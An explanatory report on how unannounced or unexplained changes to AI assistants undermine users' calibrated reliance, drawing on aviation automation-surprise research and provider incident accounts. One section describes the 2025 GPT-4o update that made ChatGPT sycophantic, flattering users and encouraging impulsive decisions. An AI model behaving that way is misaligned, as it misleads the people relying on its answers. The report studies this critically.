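# Unannounced changes in AI assistants and their effect on how well users judge when to rely on them

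## What is calibrated reliance, and what counts as an unannounced change?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers questions, drafts text or carries out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. Most assistants run on the provider's computers, so the provider can change them at any time, and users get the new version on their next request without installing anything. People who use an assistant every day learn from experience which of its answers they can accept and which they need to check. Their reliance is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the assistant is, overall and for each kind of task. An unannounced change can break that match, because users go on applying what they learned from the earlier version.

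An invented example, used throughout, is a paralegal who asks an AI assistant to summarize contracts. For the first few months, the paralegal compared every summary with its contract. The parties, payment terms and obligations were always right, but the dates were sometimes wrong, usually because the summary gave the signing date when the contract took effect later. So the paralegal began looking up every date in the contract and passing on the rest of the summary unread. This is a good habit as long as the assistant stays the same, because the paralegal checks the part of the summary where errors occur.

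### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines. The review treats trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is therefore an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. In the framework the review adopts from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because switching it on takes too long. A paralegal with forty contracts due by evening may rely on an assistant's dates without checking them, despite trusting it no more than the day before.

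Trust and reliance tend to move together. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had medical doctors work through 30 cases with a simulated AI adviser. For each case, the doctor made a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final choice, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting or redoing right output is under-reliance. The older automation literature calls these misuse and disuse. The doctors' trust levels were not randomly assigned, so these figures show an association but not how much of the difference trust caused.

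Lee and See use three terms to describe how trust relates to a machine's capability. One is *calibration*, which is how closely the two match. If 90 in 100 of an assistant's summaries are free of errors and a paralegal expects about 90 to be, the paralegal's trust is well calibrated. Expecting 99 would be overtrust, and expecting 60 would be distrust.

*Resolution* is how finely a user's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose the firm tries three assistants that get 99, 90 and 60 out of 100 summaries right, and the paralegal thinks of all three as "pretty good". The paralegal's trust has poor resolution because it barely varies across assistants that differ widely in capability.

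*Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to one part of a system or one moment in time. The paralegal's trust has high functional specificity because it covers everything except the dates. Temporal specificity is high when trust changes as capability does from moment to moment, and low when it reflects only long-term shifts. Unannounced changes mainly harm temporal specificity. A paralegal's trust can be accurate for each task on Monday and wrong on Tuesday because the assistant changed and nothing on the screen showed it.

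### How users learn where an assistant errs

Users develop this specific trust by building a mental model, a working idea of what the system does and where it fails. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, describes mental models as internal representations that people form as they interact with a system. It cites work on a collaborative game in which players' models of an AI agent consisted of its overall behavior, its knowledge of various topics and its individual outputs.

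When users decide whether to check an AI's output, the important part of their mental model is their sense of when the AI is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines this formally. The *error boundary* is a function *f* that marks each pair of an input *x* and the AI's output *h(x)* as true if the output is correct and false if it is not. The user's mental model, in its simplest version, is a second function *m* that uses only the features the user can see to mark each input as one on which the user does or does not trust the AI. The user accepts an error when *m* is true and *f* is false, and does unnecessary work when *m* is false and *f* is true.

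Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn *f* with an online game set on an assembly line. An AI partner called Marvin labels each box-like object defective or not. The player either accepts the label or presses a button to compute the right answer. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. The game generates the true labels at random, so players can't become good at the task itself and can only learn to recognize when Marvin fails.

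The payoffs show why an overall accuracy figure is of little use. A companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), sets Marvin's initial accuracy at 80%. A player who accepts everything then earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round, the same as a player who computes everything. A player who knows exactly which objects Marvin gets wrong can compute those and accept the rest, earning 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round, all of it gained by knowing the error boundary.

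Players did learn it, though not smoothly. In one player's log, Marvin failed on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to override Marvin on small red circles, but then lost more money on small blue ones. The player took about 45 rounds to learn that color made no difference. Until then, the player's mental model was over-fitted, meaning it left out some of the cases where Marvin failed. An over-general model would have included too many cases, such as every small shape.

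Simple boundaries were easier to learn than complicated ones. When Marvin's errors followed no clean rule (wrong 85% of the time inside the boundary and 15% of the time outside it), the share of players choosing correctly stayed near half. Bansal and colleagues also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove spam, so their learning curves probably overstate how well people in general learn.

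Marvin's players saw the result of every decision at once, whereas a paralegal may not find out about a bad summary for months, if ever. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that this difference matters a good deal. Its participants were as likely to be persuaded by a language model that had been wrong in the last four trials as by one that had been right. Reliance fell to roughly chance level only when people were already very confident in their own answer and received feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful.

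### When the assistant changes and the habit does not

Suppose the provider cuts the amount of computation that the assistant spends on each request, and summaries of long contracts begin to leave out the cap on liability. The paralegal checks the dates, finds them in order and passes the summary on. The habit has become unsafe. (Aviation researchers would recognize something close to a mode error, an action that suits one state of a system but comes when the system is in another.)

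Suppose instead that the provider adds a tool that copies dates straight from the contract's text, and the dates are always right. The paralegal still looks up every one. No wrong dates reach the client, but the checking is now a waste of time. In both cases *f* has changed but *m* has not.

In an example modeled on one from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor learns over a year that she can trust an AI system's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is more accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

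An *unannounced change* is a change in how a deployed assistant behaves that the provider does not tell its users about. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a related term, "silent update", as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. In the paper's scoring of providers, a disclosure counts only if it ties the change to a named version and a date. A change can be unannounced without being a silent update. For example, if the paralegal works in a contract tool that a software company built on a provider's model, a dated notice in the provider's developer documentation may reach the software company but not the paralegal.

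An *unexplained change* is one that users know about without knowing what now works differently. For example, the October 7 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a new version behind the model name `chat-latest` but does not describe how its behavior differs from the last one. Many notices explain only part of a change. In May, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) described an update to GPT-5.5 Instant as easier to read, more natural in conversation and less prone to long or bullet-heavy answers. That description informs users about style, but it would not help the paralegal decide whether to keep checking dates.

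Two other things can look to a user like a change to the assistant. One is random variation. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so an unchanged system can answer the same request with the right date in the morning and a wrong one in the afternoon. If 5% of summaries contain a wrong date and errors are independent, about one in twelve batches of ten summaries will contain two or more wrong dates. A paralegal who took such a batch as a sign of an update would usually be mistaken.

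Developers can reduce the variation with settings such as a low "temperature", which makes the choice of words less random, or a fixed seed for the random numbers. Abraham and Bucknall point out that these settings only steady the output of one version and don't ensure that the same version will still be running next month. Some models don't have all of these settings. GPT-6 Astra, for example, does not accept a custom temperature.

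The other is a change in the user's own work. Suppose the firm takes on a property client, and the paralegal starts uploading scanned leases with handwritten amendments. The assistant and its error boundary have not changed, but errors rise because more of the inputs now fall on the wrong side of that boundary. The paralegal can keep the old habit for the old contracts and add to it for the leases. After an unannounced change, the paralegal would have to reassess when to rely on the assistant even for familiar contracts.

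### Where changes occur

What people call "the model" is only one component of an assistant. Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release into three layers.

At the *model layer*, the provider changes the network itself. It may train the weights (the numbers that determine the network's output) further, or replace the model with a smaller one trained to imitate the original. It may also quantize the model, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model takes less memory and costs less to run.

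The *system layer* is everything around the network that shapes an answer. It includes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the provider adds to each conversation, and the filters that screen requests and replies. It also includes the documents and tools the model can use, the router that sends each request to one of several models, and the "thinking" budget, which is the amount of computation allowed before an answer. Both changes in the paralegal's story were made in the system layer, and neither changed the network's weights. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules on AI focus mainly on the model layer, although many changes happen in the system layer.

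The *surface layer* is where the user interacts with the assistant. A model may behave one way in a chat app and another way through the API, the channel by which other software sends it requests. For instance, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same OpenAI model can respond differently in the two places. Abraham and Bucknall also put substitution during a session in this layer, where a conversation begins with one model and continues with another. The layers can overlap, since a router in the system layer may make the substitution. The scheme is useful to users because it shows that an assistant can change at any of the three layers while its name stays the same.

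### Aliases and snapshots

Developers can partly protect themselves from unannounced changes by choosing which kind of model name their software requests. A *snapshot* is one fixed version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, snapshots let a developer lock in a version so that performance and behavior stay consistent. An *alias* is a name that can point to different versions over time. The alias `chat-latest` appeared on May 28, 2026, and OpenAI had pointed it to a new version three times by early October. Software that requests `chat-latest` gets each new version without any change to its code.

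Users can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot.

A snapshot also doesn't freeze the whole assistant. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for the life of a model name, but the router, safety filters and word-sampling logic can still change, and Anthropic acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. The differences can be larger. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how images reached the models. Results on visual tasks improved while the model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

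A paralegal using a chat app has less information about the model version than those developers do, and often sees only a family name such as "GPT-5". Abraham and Bucknall's sample included seven providers that run both an API and a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

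## What did research on cockpits and cars find about automation that changes unseen?

In the "glass cockpit" airliners of the 1980s, screens replaced many of the dials, and a computer could fly the aircraft along a programmed route. Pilots spent less time flying by hand and more time instructing the computer and monitoring it. The automation's behavior could change while the controls looked much the same. Researchers who studied these pilots developed terms for such unseen changes, and others later applied them to cars.

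### Modes, mode errors and surprises

A *mode* is one of several distinct ways a machine can behave. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a universal remote control that works the TV, the stereo, the cable box and the video recorder. Someone presses the "VCR" button, starts a film, and presses "mute" when the phone rings. Nothing happens, because in VCR mode the remote does not send commands to the TV. This is a *mode error*, because the same press would have been right in TV mode. The remote has no display to show its mode, so viewers can avoid the error only by remembering which mode button they pressed last.

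Early research on mode errors looked at devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when somebody pressed a button. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that cockpit automation had outgrown that research. (The report collects several of their papers, and the one on mode errors appeared in *Human Factors* in 1995.) An airliner's flight management system, the computer that steers it along its route, can change mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or nears an unsafe speed. This can happen without any command from the pilot at that moment, so a pilot can make a mistake by doing nothing.

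Sarter and Woods therefore added the idea of *mode awareness*, a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Anticipation matters because pilots can't watch every indicator all the time. Expecting a change leads them to look at the right one, so they easily miss changes they don't expect.

An Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990 had entered a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle, the aircraft maintains its speed by descending, and the computer ignores any altitude limits the pilots have programmed. There were at least three ways to enter this mode, including selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realize the aircraft was that close, and so had no reason to expect that selecting a lower altitude would change the mode. The crew discovered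 the change only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call it an *automation surprise* when automation does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The term comes from a chapter they had published with Charles Billings the year before. The sequence begins when the system changes state because of a sensor reading, its own internal logic or an instruction with an unintended effect. The displays usually contain some evidence of the change, but crews generally don't notice it. They keep planning for the state they believe the system is in, and are surprised only when the aircraft does something visibly wrong, such as flying through an altitude where it should have leveled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

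According to Woods and Sarter, the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediate command, the crew's mental model has gaps, and the feedback is weak. They paraphrase one comment from the cockpit as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

### What pilots knew about the flight management system

Sarter and Woods first looked for those gaps by sending a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline who flew the Boeing 737-300, and 135 (15%) replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. The incidents the pilots described are more informative than these percentages, which are a rough guide at best because few pilots replied and those who had had trouble may have been keener to do so.

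Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, the pilot had set a rate of climb or descent that proved too steep for a safe speed, so the system switched itself to another mode. The aircraft could then start climbing or descending at a very different rate.

Another 54 reports bear more directly on updates. While the survey was under way, three slightly different versions of the flight management software were in use. Pilots would type an altitude restriction in the format that one version accepted and find that another rejected it. The message "Invalid Entry" didn't help them find the right format. This often happened under time pressure, and in some cases it contributed to an aircraft violating its assigned altitude. Sarter and Woods noted that software changes throughout a system's life and that poor version control can cause difficulties for crews.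 These pilots knew at once that something was wrong because the computer refused the entry, whereas an AI assistant will usually accept the same request after an update and answer it differently.

Sarter and Woods then tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 on regular routes, and six were about to finish part of their training on it. Each pilot flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while an instructor played both the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built the flight around the problems from the survey and asked the pilots questions during quiet stretches.

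Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up an approach, but they had more trouble with unusual situations. Before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, will push the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

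Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the glideslope, a radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, yet some pilots took several minutes to notice. The finding is relevant to any system where the sign of a change is something missing, such as a clause dropped from a contract summary. The observation is rough because the researchers did not time the delays precisely. The takeoff result is also limited because it rests on what pilots said they would do. Two said they would hold the throttles back by hand, which might have worked.

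The pilots also seem to have overestimated how well they understood the system. In the survey, 54% of those new to glass cockpits said there were modes they didn't understand, compared with 11% of those who had flown one before. Based on answers like these, Sarter and Woods would have expected the experienced pilots to have fewer and milder problems in the simulator than they did. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The researchers attributed this to pilots getting by with a few familiar methods, so that they seldom face situations that would expose a gap in their knowledge.

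A later questionnaire suggests that long experience doesn't close these gaps by itself. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had surprised a crew, and analyzed 178 of the questionnaires. In one event, the aircraft turned too sharply toward a radio course and overshot it, as it might have done under manual control, and 83% of the pilots gave only acceptable explanations. Only 29% did so for an aircraft that did not follow a change of runway, and 21% for one that missed its altitude restrictions. The last two events depended on data and calculations inside the flight computer that the pilots could not easily see.

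Captains in the sample averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft, and first officers about 2,100. But rank, flight hours and experience with automation did not predict which pilots explained the events well. People can experience many such events without learning much from them if the information needed to understand them is hidden.

### Modeling the machine and its user

Asaf Degani and his collaborators instead drew the machine as a diagram of states, with arrows for the events that move it from one state to another, and compared the diagram with what the user can see. Andre and Degani's main example is a car's cruise control, taken from an incident in which Degani was the driver.

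On a rainy night, in slow traffic, Degani set the cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, drove at about 60 for some ten miles, and forgot that the cruise control was still on. He took his foot off the pedal on an exit ramp, expecting to coast into a bend. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again with a jolt, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which was empty because it was late.

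Two of the states in the diagram explain what happened. In one, the cruise control is on but has no set speed, and the driver controls the car. In the other, the cruise control is engaged at 40, and the driver is overriding it by pressing the accelerator. In that car, the switches were in the same position in both states, and no light showed which one was active. When the driver lifts a foot off the accelerator, the car keeps slowing in the first state but stops slowing at 40 in the second.

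The problem can be put in symbols. Let *d(s)* be what the user can see when the machine is in state *s*, and let *δ(s, e)* be the state that follows after event *e*. A user who relies on the display can't predict the result of *e* if there are two states *s* and *t* such that

*d(s) = d(t)*, but *δ(s, e)* and *δ(t, e)* are states in which the machine behaves differently.

Andre and Degani hold that a user should not have to remember past states to know the present one. By that standard, even a driver who perfectly understood the cruise control could not have predicted the jolt. This example separates two problems that the pilot studies often found together, gaps in a user's mental model and states that look identical. Better training can fill the gaps, but the remedy for identical-looking states has to include a better display or a simpler machine.

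The mental model *m* that Bansal and colleagues define for users of AI has the same limit, because it depends only on features the user can see. If two versions of an assistant look the same but fail on different inputs, no single *m* can be right for both.

A diagram of this kind shows where a user could become confused, but not how often that will happen or how bad the results will be. It also requires the designer to list the machine's states, which is practical for a cruise control and for parts of an aircraft.

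### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after their crews could not overcome the effects of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had added this function to make the control column feel as it did in the earlier 737NG. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues use a model of the aircraft's trim system to examine the crashes, concentrating on the Lion Air flight. Citing the Indonesian accident report, they state that the Lion Air crew did not know about MCAS.

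The trim system tilts the aircraft's nose up or down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail. Pilots can move the stabilizer themselves, and the autopilot, the speed trim system and MCAS can move it automatically. Automatic trim sometimes fails and keeps pushing the nose the wrong way. As a safeguard, a switch under the cockpit floor stops the trim motor when the pilot moves the control column against the trim. If a faulty autopilot is pushing the nose down, pulling back on the column stops the trim motor.

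MCAS has to work while the pilot is pulling back, so the design disables the floor switch whenever MCAS is active. When the pilot feels the nose go down and pulls back, the pull stops the trim if MCAS is inactive but has no effect on it if MCAS is active. Barshi and colleagues classify this as a mode error. The aircraft's behavior would have looked inconsistent to the pilots, even though the designers could predict it exactly.

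The Lion Air crew had other problems before MCAS became active. A sensor on the left side was giving false readings of the angle at which the wing met the air. As the aircraft left the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall, and it kept shaking. Alerts then warned that the instruments on the left and right sides showed different airspeeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, as pilots normally do after takeoff, they armed MCAS without knowing it. The captain later extended the flaps again, which would have kept MCAS off if they had stayed out, but the crew then retracted them a second time.

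Each of the 21 times MCAS pushed the nose down while the captain was flying, he brought it back up with the trim switch on his control column. He never mentioned this to the first officer, and Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully aware of doing it. When he handed over control, the first officer did not use the switch enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The captain had, in effect, adapted to the aircraft's behavior without being able to pass on what he had learned. This interpretation is partly conjecture, because it rests on flight data and a transcript of what the pilots said aloud.

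Barshi and colleagues conclude that a formal model made during design could have exposed the conflict, and that a clear mode indication, an alert or better education could have made it visible to crews. They did the analysis after the accidents, when they knew where to look, so it doesn't prove that designers would have found the problem in time. The Ethiopian crash is also hard to explain by secrecy alone, because that crew had supposedly been told about MCAS and had gone over the procedure for disabling it. Knowing that a function exists may not be enough when people have to recognize its effects among several other alarms within minutes.

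### Software updates in cars

Carmakers can now change a vehicle after its owner has learned to drive it. Tesla sends its cars "over-the-air" updates through the internet. Some change a color on the screen, and others have added automated driving.

For *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) rented three 2018 Model 3 cars from private owners in North Carolina and put each through four tests. One test imitated roadworks, with a painted lane shift and a row of traffic cones. Two of the cars steered around the cones on all ten of their runs, but the third did not steer away on any of its ten. On the highway, the third car also veered from side to side and hit the rumble strips. Of its 23 periods of automated driving, 7 ended in unsafe behavior, compared with none of the 126 for the other two cars.

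Between them, the cars ran three software versions during the 11 days of testing. The car that did worst had received an update the evening before testing began, and its owner had not yet used Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on the new version. The update may not explain the result, because this car also had a different computer chip and all-wheel drive, and its owner had noticed similar problems with earlier versions in the first hour or two after fast charging. Bauchwitz and Cummings acknowledge that three cars are too few to separate the effects of software from those of hardware or of the individual vehicle.

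They nevertheless conclude that over-the-air updates may introduce hidden safety problems, and that the practice should be re-examined for safety-critical functions. Their tests more firmly support a narrower claim, that three cars of the same model and year behaved so differently that habits learned in one could be dangerous in another. The tests used one driver following a script and measured how the cars behaved, not how ordinary drivers respond to an update.

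Dikmen (2017), *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles*, is a thesis that includes a survey of 121 Tesla owners from the spring of 2016. Most reported checking more than one source of information when their car's software was updated. To learn about the car's features in general, they used online sources more than the owner's manual, and the manual more than friends or colleagues. Dikmen recruited them through online forums and social media, which probably explains some of their preference for online sources. They were also early adopters, and over half rated themselves expert computer users.

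Drivers also learned from experience on the road. Among those who had used Autopilot, 62% had seen it do something unexpected at least once. About three quarters of the 91 incidents they described involved lane detection, such as a car trying to take an exit ramp or swerving when it lost the lane markings. Almost all the drivers took over, and most switched Autopilot back on afterward. Some thought trial and error should be part of learning where the system fails.

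These owners knew their cars had been updated and were trying to find out what had changed, so their situation was closer to an unexplained change than an unannounced one. Even these motivated drivers had to piece the answer together from several sources. A questionnaire can't establish whether what they read was correct or changed how they drove.

### Disputes over automation surprise

Accidents are a poor guide to how automation surprises usually end. For *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots and found that surprises were common, at about three per pilot per year, but rarely had serious consequences. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state.

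Woods and Sarter had already argued that pilots and airlines learn to work around awkward automation by avoiding some features, writing procedures for others and warning each other about the rest. In their account, a surprise leads to an accident only when it coincides with other trouble, such as fatigue, poor crew coordination or a situation that training did not cover. "Automation surprise" is therefore seldom a full explanation of a crash. In the Lion Air crash, the false sensor readings, the continuous stall warning and the silence between the pilots also contributed.

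Researchers also disagree about what causes automation surprises. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) uses a field survey to compare two accounts of how they arise. An earlier report that Sidney Dekker wrote for the Dutch Safety Board, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), treats the crash of a Turkish Airlines 737 near Amsterdam as an automation surprise and devotes a chapter to training and "buggy mental models".

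One account measures the individual pilot's thinking against a norm and treats a surprise as a sign that the pilot failed to notice or understand something. The other treats understanding as spread across the crew and their instruments, and as something people keep revising as they try to make sense of events. De Boer and Dekker found that their data fitted this "sensemaking" account well.

If surprises come from inattention, the obvious response is to tell pilots to monitor more carefully, but if pilots are making reasonable sense of the cues they have, better cues should help more. The simulator results fit the second explanation, since pilots missed the loss of the glideslope while looking straight at the display. But surveys depend on what pilots remember and choose to report, and evidence that fits the second explanation doesn't rule out lapses of attention in particular cases.

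### How far the comparison with assistants holds

The conditions that Woods and Sarter describe also occur with AI assistants. When a provider cuts the computation spent on each request, the paralegal has given no command, sees no sign of the change and still has a mental model of the earlier version. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that the problem is worse with AI than with older automation. People can't inspect the logic of a system built by machine learning, so they have to learn its limits through use. If the system then changes, they may not know that it has, or how to revise what they learned. Endsley bases this argument on earlier research rather than an experiment on updates. She is also describing systems that keep learning as they encounter new situations, whereas an assistant may change in larger steps, when its provider releases a new version.

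The comparison is weaker in other respects. A flight management system has a finite set of modes. Manufacturers document them, airlines train pilots to use them, and pilots must pass a simulator test. MCAS was alarming partly because it was an exception. A designer could diagram an AI assistant's settings, but nobody has a complete list of the ways it can behave, and most users have no training.

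An update also differs from a mode change. A cockpit switches among a fixed set of modes, which a pilot can learn in advance. An update changes the system itself, so the old behavior may be gone for good and the user can't have practiced with the new one. The closest cases in aviation are the three versions of the flight management software and the change from the 737NG to the MAX. The much larger body of research on modes is good evidence that skilled people can miss changes they did not command, but it provides little information about how long people take to relearn a replaced system.

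Mismatches are also harder to notice with an assistant than in a cockpit. When an aircraft flies through its assigned altitude, the mismatch usually becomes obvious within minutes. A summary that leaves out the cap on liability looks like any other summary, and even if the paralegal spots the error, it could be due to chance rather than a change in the assistant. Many mismatches with an assistant may therefore never surprise the user. The figure of three surprises per pilot per year can't be used to estimate how often assistants change unnoticed, and a user who has not been surprised can't conclude that nothing has changed.

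Some changes within an assistant do work like modes, such as a router's switch to another model partway through a conversation, a change in the thinking budget, or a change in the permission setting, which determines what the assistant may do without asking. Suppose the paralegal's assistant can either draft emails for approval or send them directly. If the paralegal writes "Summarize this contract for the client" thinking the assistant will only draft the email, but it is set to send, the client receives a summary that nobody has checked. This is a mode error in the original sense. Settings like these are few enough to list, and the assistant could show the current one on the screen, which is the minimum that Andre and Degani ask of any machine with modes.

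## How do assistants change without notice, and what do providers disclose?

Most of what outsiders know about changes to deployed assistants comes from accounts that providers publish after users complain. These accounts are detailed and often frank, but they are a skewed sample because providers rarely investigate changes that quietly improved an assistant or were too small for anyone to report. The cases below show how unannounced changes happen and how long they can last, but not how common they are or how many make an assistant worse.

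### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early measurement came from researchers outside OpenAI. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its programming answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, which Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) still cite as evidence of drift in *Test Before You Deploy*. The first version of Chen, Zaharia and Zou's paper also reported that GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

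Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that changed behavior is not the same as lost capability. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which chat windows use to display code neatly. Those marks stop the answer from running if a program executes all of it, and the test did not check whether the code between them was correct. The test of primes had used only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, they found that the March version called almost everything prime and the June version called almost everything composite. A test using only primes could therefore give the March version a high score and the June version a low one, even though neither could tell primes from composites.

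The reply is convincing about capability, but it is less reassuring for people who had built habits around the March version. Software that ran GPT-4's code without first stripping the formatting would have stopped working, even if the code was good. A change in behavior can make users worse at judging when to rely on an assistant, even when the assistant is as capable as before.

### The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic

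On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI made a change at the model layer, replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one it had trained further. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Suppose the paralegal often asked, "The liability cap survives termination, doesn't it?" After the update, a "yes" would be much weaker evidence than before that the cap did survive, because the new version agreed too readily, but the answer would look the same on the screen.

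According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a regular user could have encountered the old model, the new one, the new one with a corrective prompt, and the old one again.

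OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had included too little detail about what had changed. In the year since GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. After the rollback, it promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations.

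### Routers that choose the model

GPT-5 arrived in ChatGPT in August 2025 with a new router, which chose between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. The router failed for part of the first day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Axios also reported this explanation in *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). People who first tried GPT-5 that day were basing their mental model of it on a fault that OpenAI then repaired. Altman also said that OpenAI was adjusting how the router chose between models, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

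On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the router would soon also send conversations that showed signs of "acute distress" to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. By late September OpenAI was testing this with a broader trigger, which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described as covering "sensitive and emotional topics" in a statement that Willison (2025) also reproduced. The system could switch models for a single message and then switch back, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

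The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that users received no notification when the switch happened. It also described one user's tests, in which harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona triggered the switch. Informal tests like these can show that the trigger was broad, but not how often it affected ordinary conversations.

OpenAI had disclosed the routing policy in a blog post weeks ahead. But someone deciding whether to check a particular answer needs to know which model wrote it, and they can't learn that from the post.

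### Faults that looked like ordinary variation

Some changes surprise the provider as well. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude reported worse answers, but according to InfoQ (2025), the problem first looked like normal variation in performance. The cause was three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often. Chishti and colleagues report that up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

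*Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on Anthropic's status page, shows how slowly users got an explanation. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4 from August 5 and worsened on August 29. Another began on August 26 and affected both Sonnet 4 and a smaller model, Haiku 3.5. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared. It confirmed two of the bugs on September 9 and published a technical account on September 17. It thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

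Anthropic denied ever lowering quality on purpose to cope with demand. Intent matters for judging the company, but users misjudge when to rely on the assistant in the same way whether a decision or a bug lowered its quality.

A similar episode in 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes at the system layer.

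On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, its thinking budget, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was much faster but gave slightly worse results. Anthropic announced this change in a message inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting more prominent, but most people left it on medium, and on April 7 the company went back to a higher default.

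On March 26, Anthropic changed its software to speed up resuming sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so one programmer could run into it while a colleague did not.

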